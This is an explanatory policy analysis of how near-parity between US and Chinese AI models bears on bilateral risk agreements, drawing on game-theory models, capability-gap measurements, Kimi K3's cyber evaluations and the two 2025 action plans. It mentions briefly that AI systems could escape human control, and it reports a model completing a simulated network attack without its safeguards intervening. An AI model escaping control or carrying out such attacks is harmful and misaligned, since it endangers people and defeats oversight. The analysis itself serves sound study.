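# Does US–China near-parity in AI strengthen or weaken the case for bilateral AI risk agreements?

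## The question and the three arguments about a narrow gap

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and since 2024 their governments have talked off and on about its risks. During 2025 and 2026, the best Chinese AI models drew close to the best American ones. They now trail by months or less on broad tests, a situation known as near-parity. Near-parity may not hold for every skill, and it does not hold for chips. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 per cent of the AI computing power of American firms in 2026.

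Observers disagree about what near-parity means for bilateral AI risk agreements. These include any understanding between the US and Chinese governments meant to reduce dangers from AI, from a hotline to a verified halt in development. Some conclude that the two countries must now negotiate limits because neither can make itself safe alone. Others expect a close contest to make both countries race harder, or fear that the United States is losing the lead that gives China a reason to negotiate.

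### What the gap measures

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so the label moves to new models every few months. Regulators who want a fixed threshold tend to base it on the amount of computation used in training. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, South Korea's rules use roughly 10²⁶ operations as a reference point, and a Chinese standards framework sets a special tier near the same number.

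Developers need compute (chips, data centres and electricity) for that calculation. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides a laboratory's use of compute into three parts: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. All three draw on the same chips, so a laboratory that gives more of them to safety has fewer left for getting ahead.

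The capability gap is the difference in what the two countries' best models can do at a given date. The simplest way to measure it is to give both models the same tests and compare their scores. But a difference of a few points is hard to interpret, because its importance depends on the test and on how fast scores are rising. Evaluators therefore often convert the difference into time by finding the date when American models performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The number of months since that date is the raw lead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this with a suite of tests and estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

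A government deciding how long it could pause without losing its lead needs to know the catch-up time, which is how many months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. This can be much longer than the raw lead. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up. This is because a follower advances both through its own research and through diffusion, in which knowledge spreads from the leader through publications, open models, copying or theft. Diffusion is fast while there is much left to learn and slows as the gap closes, so the follower covers the last stretch almost entirely through its own research. Gan took both figures from a published scenario and did not measure them, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact figures.

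### Three kinds of agreement

Confidence-building measures are the least demanding option, since they limit no one's capabilities. ABC News (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings at which technical experts compare their methods for testing models before release. Under their proposal, each side would share what it does and adopt what it finds useful, without waiting for the other to do the same.

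In a shared prohibition, both governments rule out a particular use of AI. The one clear example dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan (2026), Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that this single sentence took more than a year to negotiate. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's restraint depended on the other's, since each government had its own reasons for the policy and the negotiators settled when and where to announce it. McGuire doubts that similar prohibitions will follow, because there is no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

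A verified limit is a cap or pause on AI development that each side can check the other is keeping. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most fully developed written proposal for one. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and each of the two would gather its own evidence that the other is complying. Checking compliance is the hard part. As Sullivan observes, inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but it is much harder to count algorithms or work out everything that a given algorithm can do.

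The US and China would care far more about the size of the capability gap when signing a verified limit than when signing an agreement on an incident channel, because the limit would freeze or reshape the gap and the channel would not affect it.

### Three arguments from the same fact

**The joint-limit argument** starts from dangers that threaten both countries whichever of them builds the AI, such as a system that escapes human control or one that helps a terrorist group make a pathogen. If developers must slow down to make powerful models safe, a country with a lead of several years could do so alone, but one with a lead of months would soon fall behind, and a less careful rival would then build the dangerous model anyway. In that case, the two countries can be safe only by slowing down together, and each will want proof that the other has done so.

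Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, come close to this position. They wrote in April 2025 that the gap had closed substantially, that chip controls were only delaying China's development of very powerful AI, and that it was unrealistic to aim for a world where only the United States has such systems. They concluded that Washington should work with Beijing on catastrophic risks while continuing to compete. They did not call for a pause, but wanted guardrails that each side could verify, probably by tracking compute use.

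The most disputable premise is that safety requires slowing down at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) holds that each country can advance the technology and reduce its risks at the same time, for its own security and regardless of what the other does. If precautions slow development so little that this is possible, a narrow gap does not force either country to negotiate a limit.

**The racing argument** holds that near-parity increases danger and reduces trust. It assumes that the leading country stands to win a large military or economic prize, and that when the two are nearly level, a small extra effort can change who leads. Saving a few weeks by skipping safety tests might then decide the contest. Because each government knows this and knows that the other does too, both cut corners, and each suspects the other of offering restraint to gain time.

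*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds this pattern in a model of two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In one region of the model, called "preemption", a race is the only stable outcome even if both states expect it to end badly. Preemption dominates near parity, where states are most tempted to cut corners. But if both states think a loss of control would be bad enough, pausing becomes the better choice for each.

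**The leverage argument** is that China will concede less in negotiations when the gap is narrow. The United States can withhold chips and access to its models, and it can offer to restrain AI systems that China has reason to fear. Both are worth more to Beijing when American models are far ahead. When they are only slightly ahead, Chinese leaders can expect China to catch up on its own, and they see a limit on AI development as a way to keep China second.

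McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, gives the fullest version. He argues that no effective agreement is possible while China thinks it can close an eight-month gap and does not fear reprisal for breaking its word. He would close the loopholes in American export controls to extend the lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. He expects that Beijing would then see even modest constraints on American AI as worth negotiating for, and would comply because the US could use its superior models to detect and punish cheating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used similar reasoning in May 2026 when he attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

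Not everyone agrees that a wide lead helps. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay from the spring of 2026, argues from the history of nuclear weapons that serious talks on control will have to wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. A wide lead could also give the weaker side leverage by making it desperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and has a model that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war, and the two governments then sign a mostly one-way agreement under which China checks that American development is going slowly.

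### The prisoner's dilemma and the security dilemma

Much of this debate depends on why two governments might both race when both would prefer not to. The standard explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if neither did. Gan gives a numerical example. Each figure in the table is the payoff to country A, and country B faces the same choices and payoffs.

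| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **A advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If B pauses, A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If B advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both advance and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by both pausing.

The figures are illustrative. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control of the technology is worth 4, which the two split evenly if they make the same choice. A catastrophe destroys all of this. Its probability is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Two countries that pause therefore get 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 each, while a country that advances alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

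If one country's advance carried a 35 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 20, the payoff from advancing alone would be 2.45, slightly less than from joint restraint, and neither country would want to cheat if it trusted the other to comply. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence has this structure, because it could lead to war between the great powers, loss of control over the technology, or a dangerous concentration of power at home. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. Verification is less demanding in a trust dilemma because it only has to reassure governments that already want to comply.

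At the other extreme, both sides may prefer the race. In a single round of the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each if both choose unsafe development and 1 each if both choose safe development, so they have nothing to negotiate about until risk accumulates over many rounds. Across the whole game, two safe players expect 59 each, and two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by the chance that disaster does not wipe out their winnings. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent, both would do better by playing safe.

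The security dilemma adds the problem of reading a rival's intentions. A country that arms only to protect itself can frighten its neighbour into arming too, leaving both less secure. The dilemma is most severe when observers cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and when striking first gives an advantage. AI makes defensive and offensive preparations hard to tell apart, since a model that speeds up scientific research may also help to plan an attack. Beliefs alone can start the spiral. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. The same work warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start once that story takes hold.

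### How much an agreement is worth, and whether it can be had

"The case for an agreement" can mean the agreement's value or its feasibility. Its value is how much better off both countries would be with it than without it. In the table, each country's payoff rises from 1.0 to 2.5, a gain of 1.5. Its feasibility is how likely the two governments are to reach the agreement and then keep it. This depends partly on the temptation to cheat, which in the table is the extra 0.7 a country gets by advancing while the other pauses.

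Many valuable agreements are not feasible. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman into why arms control is rare. Inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a state's security depends on, and the state may then prefer an arms race. Roussel and colleagues see the same division between value and feasibility in the debate about a moratorium on superintelligence. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that no one should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but most critics of the moratorium object that states would not stick to it.

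An agreement's feasibility depends partly on its value. In Gan's model, neither country will spend more on monitoring than it stands to gain from the agreement, so cooperation fails if discouraging cheats would cost more than that. A more valuable agreement can therefore justify more expensive monitoring, but it may still fail if cheating is very tempting or very hard to detect in time.

Near-parity could make an agreement both more valuable and less feasible. The joint-limit argument is mostly about value, and the leverage argument is about what China would sign. The racing argument concerns both. If a close contest leads both countries to cut corners, an agreement that stopped them would prevent more harm, but the same contest makes them less willing to trust each other to keep it. Someone could consistently accept all three arguments and still not know whether near-parity strengthens or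 weakens the case on balance. The evidence comes from eight cases: the launch of a Chinese model, the two governments' action plans of 2025, the American strategy of holding a lead through chip controls, two formal models, the nuclear arms talks, a draft treaty and the summits of 2026.

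## How narrow the gap is: the launch of Kimi K3

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some experts thought the United States was three years or more ahead of China in AI. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that the estimates then shrank to months and, in July 2026, to weeks.

DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released in January 2025, did the most to bring the estimates of the gap down to months. It shook stock markets around the world because it challenged American models at a lower cost, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Later tests by CAISI suggest that R1 had come close to American models in only some skills. CAISI compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about seven months after R1. R1 scored 87.5 per cent to GPT-5's 89.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but 16.7 per cent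 to GPT-5's 73.5 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

### From test scores to months

CAISI reported in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI settled its list before seeing the results and included non-public tests, which developers have less chance to prepare for.

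CAISI converts scores into months with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each AI model is treated like a student with a level of capability, θ, and each task like an exam question with a level of difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between the two:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. This puts all the models on one scale, even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

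On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds of success. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI then plots capability against release date. It draws one line through the American models that set new records and another through the Chinese ones, and the horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months. One check is that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old at the time. This lag measures how far behind the Chinese models are, not how long they would take to catch up.

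The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that independent measurements show a steady gap while CAISI's show a widening one. But Epoch AI, a research group with a similar index, calculates that Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months since 2023, and its average of seven months is close to CAISI's figure. CAISI's next result was also more favourable to China. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

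### Kimi K3 on general rankings

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Developers on the evaluation site Arena, who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites. K3 also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's broader text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

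The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reports that K3 scored 57, three points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked higher. When K3 launched, Fable 5 had been out for 37 days and GPT-5.6 Sol for seven.

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks it chose itself. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) points out that 24 of the 35 tested either vision or the ability to carry out tasks as an agent. None of the 35 tested cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, the skills that matter most for an agreement on catastrophic risk.

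### Kimi K3 on cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested one of those skills within a week of the launch. K3 performed significantly below the best American models on both main tests (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code on the target machine, which amounts to taking it over. K3 scored 32 per cent but never reached the final stage. The most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In CAISI's tests two weeks earlier, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on the same benchmark.

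The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's computer network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven of ten.

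UK AISI and CAISI concluded from that one success that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier than a real attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The assessment was preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone. The testers also switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability.

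The cyber gap looks much smaller when measured in months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older, and K3 did better than GLM-5.2. But American cyber capabilities advanced so quickly in early 2026 that a few months made a large difference, so a four-month lead may matter more now than a longer lead did in 2024.

### What a 3 per cent gap measures

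ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the preceding year, then fell to 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. It fell to about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

The latest figure comes from LiveBench, a public benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). The 2.3-point gap is 2.8 per cent of the higher score. If the scores are read as percentages of the available marks, DeepSeek's model lost about 14 per cent more marks than Anthropic's (18.9 points against 16.6).

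A percentage gap also depends heavily on how hard the test is. CAISI's results for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 show how far it can vary between the same two models:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap as a share of the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% | 9% |
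| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Both models score near full marks in school mathematics, so that test cannot show whether one is better. PortBench is harder, and CAISI keeps it private. Other published percentages have the same weakness. In April, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent (Caixin Global, 2026); a month later, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent.

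Bloomberg Intelligence's series is good evidence that Chinese models improved faster than American ones on a public benchmark during 2026. It does not show that Chinese models are 3 per cent less capable, or how many months China would need to catch up.

### Has China caught up?

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published an article called *China has caught up in frontier AI*. He wrote that K3 had overturned the common view of a six-to-eight-month lag, and that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* He was less certain when he spoke to Chow a few days after the launch: "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

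Others thought Fedasiuk's estimate was much too low. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind and most likely six, and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practical use. scaling01 showed that the estimated lag depends on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, which supports Fedasiuk. On Epoch AI's index, which uses item response theory as CAISI does, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Short coding tasks and agent tasks made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was strong at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

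The longer estimates of the gap are better evidence of general capability because they draw on a wider range of tests and adjust for the tests' difficulty. The shorter estimates are a fair guide to how K3 compares in everyday use.

scaling01 also estimated when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, the strongest American model in the comparison. If Moonshot and Z.ai each kept improving at their recent pace, they would get there in late December 2026. The overall Chinese trend pointed to March 2027. Counting from K3's launch, that is a wait of about five to eight months.

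This is the closest thing to a measured catch-up time, but it is probably too short, because Chinese developers achieved their recent pace while they had steadily improving American models to learn from. In Gan's model, a follower slows down without them.

### The gap at the end of 2026

By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News.

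Moonshot narrowed the gap again on 23 October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. It scored 55 on a revised form of the index, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected K3.1 Pro to become the best open-weight model in the world once Moonshot published its parameters.

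In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google released Gemini 4 Neon. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its index, which may explain part of the increase in the gap. EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days on a separate measure, the Progress Index.

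The gap may now widen further. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and an American crackdown on copying.

Over these five months, each major Chinese release narrowed the gap and each round of American releases widened it again. A government measuring the gap would see near-equality just after a Chinese launch but a clear American lead a few weeks later. The two countries could therefore enter talks with honest but very different estimates of who would gain from a freeze.

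### What public scores leave out

**Unreleased models.** Public rankings compare only released models. Anthropic's employees were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April, so measuring China's lag from the launch date understates it by up to six weeks. scaling01 suspects that American developers were holding back their best models in mid-2026 because they did not know what rules would apply to models with dangerous cyber or biological skills. American developers also spend longer on safety testing, which scaling01 thinks could add another month. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* noted at the time of K3's launch that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working on successors. No public source shows what Chinese developers are holding back, but if they usually release models quickly, they would have less in reserve.

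**Training on rivals' outputs.** Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distilling American models through millions of exchanges. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said distillation could not explain K3's performance, although OpenAI has long blamed the practice for China's progress. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution agreed that K3's abilities were real. Ball's view and OpenAI's both fit the evidence if distillation helped a laboratory that was already strong, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how much it helped.

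**Open weights.** Moonshot published K3's parameters on 27 July and K3.1 Pro's by 4 November. Anyone with enough chips can now run these models, and other developers can study and build on them. Chinese laboratories can therefore learn from one another as well as from American models, which helps explain why Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all come close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK AISI had found that the gap in cyber skills between open and closed models shrank during the year.

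Open release also spreads capabilities beyond the two countries that might sign an agreement. Moonshot limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). But users who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards, and neither government can recall the copies.

**Compute.** A week before K3's launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", a claim that The Decoder contrasted with K3's results. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, part of the explanation is that AI use took off later in China, so laboratories there spend less of their compute on serving customers and can put more of it into training.

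The US still has far more total compute than China. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's biggest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

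A country with more chips can run many more copies of an equally good model to serve customers, search for software flaws or carry out AI research. Benchmarks barely reflect this advantage because they test one copy of a model at a time.

### Near-parity by dimension

| Dimension | Main evidence | Is there near-parity? |
|---|---|---|
| General tests | CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind in June 2026; scaling01 put K3 about five months behind in July; K3.1 Pro was 3 index points behind in October and 11 to 12 in December | Yes, in the sense of a lag of months |
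| Cyber | UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 took over the target on none of 41 flaws, against 20 for the best models, and reached step 17 of 32, against 28.5 | No, although the lag in months is short |
| Compute | Epoch AI put a leading Chinese data centre at 7 per cent of the largest American one; McGuire expects China to produce 2 per cent of American firms' AI computing power | No |
| Unreleased models | Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch | Unknown; the American lead is probably longer than public tests suggest |

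The joint-limit argument depends mainly on general capability, because its premise is that a country that slowed down alone would soon lose its lead. A catch-up time of five to eight months, or somewhat more, would allow American developers a few months of extra safety testing without being overtaken, but not a pause of several years. The argument also depends on both countries being able to build dangerous systems, which does not require parity. K3 was far behind the best models in cyber skills but still completed a simulated network attack.

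The racing argument depends on what each government believes about the gap, and public rankings of general capability shape those beliefs most. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that K3's launch strengthened the case of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has shaped the Trump administration's AI policy and favours only targeted safeguards. AI company executives were already arguing that they could not slow down because China might catch up. Unreleased models add to the pressure to race, since neither government can be sure how close the other's best system is.

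The leverage argument depends most on compute, where the United States is still far ahead and has chips China needs. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic expects engagement with China on safety to be most likely to succeed if the United States keeps its lead, and fears that China will catch up if Washington leaves gaps in its chip controls. K3 does little to reduce the value of American chips to Beijing, but it gives Chinese leaders a reason to think they can keep up without making concessions to get more of them.

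## The American and Chinese action plans of July 2025

In July 2025, a year before Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the heading "Winning the Race". Days later, on 26 July, China presented its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual industry fair and diplomatic meeting.

The two plans are different kinds of document, which limits what a comparison can show. The American plan recommends 103 actions to federal agencies and usually names the agency responsible. The Chinese plan has thirteen short articles that set no deadlines and call on "all parties" to act. Diplomats tend to write such texts so that many countries can endorse them. The absence of a topic from the Chinese plan is therefore weak evidence about Beijing's policy.

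### The American plan

The White House says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and gain the most economically and militarily.

The plan has three pillars. The first, innovation, is mostly about removing regulations, spreading the use of AI and supporting research, including research on how to understand and control AI models. The second, infrastructure, covers faster permits for data centres, a larger electricity supply and chip factories in the United States. The third, international diplomacy and security, contains most of the policy towards China.

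Under the American plan, the Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models, software and standards, and federal lenders would help arrange the deals. The packages would be for "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The White House warns that if the United States fails to supply other countries, they will turn to its rivals.

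**Chip controls.** The US government would use location-checking features on advanced chips to find smuggled ones, restrict more of the parts that go into chip-making machines, and pressure allies that sell China what American firms may not. The White House presents these controls as a way to deny adversaries computing power. The plan names nothing China could do to have them relaxed, so it doesn't support the leverage argument, which depends on using chips as a bargaining tool.

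The White House complains that the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and other international bodies have produced too many burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wants American diplomats to use their position in these bodies to "counter authoritarian influence".

Under the American plan, CAISI would check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and look for back doors in foreign AI systems used in the American economy. It would also work with American developers to test whether their frontier models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. According to the plan, tests of American models are useful partly because the United States leads in AI, so the risks in those models are "a preview for what foreign adversaries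 will possess in the near future".

That reasoning depends on the size of the gap. If Chinese models trail by six months, as CAISI estimated for GLM-5.2, American officials have about six months after finding a dangerous skill in an American model before a Chinese model has it too. When the Chinese developer publishes that model's parameters, anyone could use the skill.

On biosecurity, the American plan would require research institutions with federal funding to buy made-to-order DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government would also help suppliers share data about suspicious customers, and would work with "allies and partners" to spread these practices abroad.

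### The Chinese plan

The Chinese plan describes AI as "an international public good" that brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. Most of its articles concern development: data, energy, infrastructure and the use of AI in industry and public services.

Article 10 of the Chinese plan, on safety, calls for prompt risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and "categorized and tiered management", which normally means stricter rules for riskier systems. Countries would share information about threats and develop emergency responses. They would also invest in making models easier to interpret and find ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. The article names no specific catastrophe, and the plan does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or engineered pathogens.

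Article 5 proposes cross-border communities of open-source developers, shared technical documentation and safety guidelines for open-source projects. It favours an "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". Article 2 asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which probably refers to American chip controls, although the plan does not mention them.

Article 11 of China's plan makes the United Nations "the main channel" for governing AI. It supports an independent UN scientific panel on AI and a regular UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Article 8 gives a role to international standards organisations, including the International Telecommunication Union. The White House also lists the Union among the bodies that have proposed AI rules or strategies.

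Article 12 calls on "leading countries in AI" to help poorer ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and data. It also proposes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which would presumably let one country accept another's test results.

China's best-known proposal that week, a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) headquartered in Shanghai, came from Premier Li Qiang's speech at the conference and does not appear in the plan. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that Li warned an audience mostly from developing countries that AI could become a "monopoly" and invited them to help write the rules.

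### Five questions side by side

| Question | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| What is AI risk? | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, theft of technology, back doors in foreign systems | Unreliable or uncontrollable systems, misuse, bias, poor data security, unequal access |
| Who should set the rules? | The United States and like-minded countries | All countries, mainly through the UN |
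| Is a lead a goal? | Yes: "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" | No national lead is mentioned; helping poorer countries to catch up is a goal |
| What is said of the other country? | China is a source of censorship, surveillance standards and unwelcome influence | Nothing |
| Is there room for a bilateral limit? | The international pillar proposes no limit and no talks with China | No limit is proposed, but there could be one within a global safety framework |

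Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, also noted that China's plan avoids naming the United States or any other country. China gave up little by leaving the names out. A government that wants to be seen as the host of global cooperation gains nothing by naming an opponent, and Li's remark about a monopoly made the target clear enough.

The American plan's goal of dominance would make it hard for the United States to sign a limit while the two countries are nearly equal. A joint pause would leave it with a lead of months, far short of the "unquestioned" dominance the plan seeks. American negotiators could more easily defend a limit that froze a wide lead, but China would have little reason to accept one. But the plan is only a policy document, so a president who wanted an agreement could set it aside without asking Congress.

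The tiers in the Chinese plan provide a better basis for a limit. The top tier could start at a compute threshold, as in the Chinese standards framework that GCSP describes. But the tiers determine which models get extra scrutiny, and stopping anyone from building those models would require a further step, which China has not proposed in this plan.

### What Washington has done since

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations against public evidence on 27 August 2026. It counted seven as completed, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. Agencies made the most progress on recommendations they could meet by publishing a document, and the least on those that required money, construction or the agreement of foreign governments.

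The export programme is the most advanced part of the plan's foreign policy. It drew 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected, and Commerce Department official David Fogel called it "a race America has to win" (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). In November the department chose 33 groups of companies, which will get priority in export reviews (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Nineteen companies lead the groups, including Microsoft and IBM (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, 2026). In August the Wilson Center had found no public financing commitment for any export package.

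The United States has also built a coalition called Pax Silica, which works on common standards, AI infrastructure security, and supply chains for chips and minerals. Thirty-five countries signed its statement on AI opportunities in June 2026.

CAISI has published its tests of Chinese models, but the Wilson Center could not tell whether other agencies use the results. Work on biosecurity has moved more slowly. The audit found neither the new mechanism for enforcing DNA screening nor the system for sharing data about suspicious customers, although some of this work may be secret.

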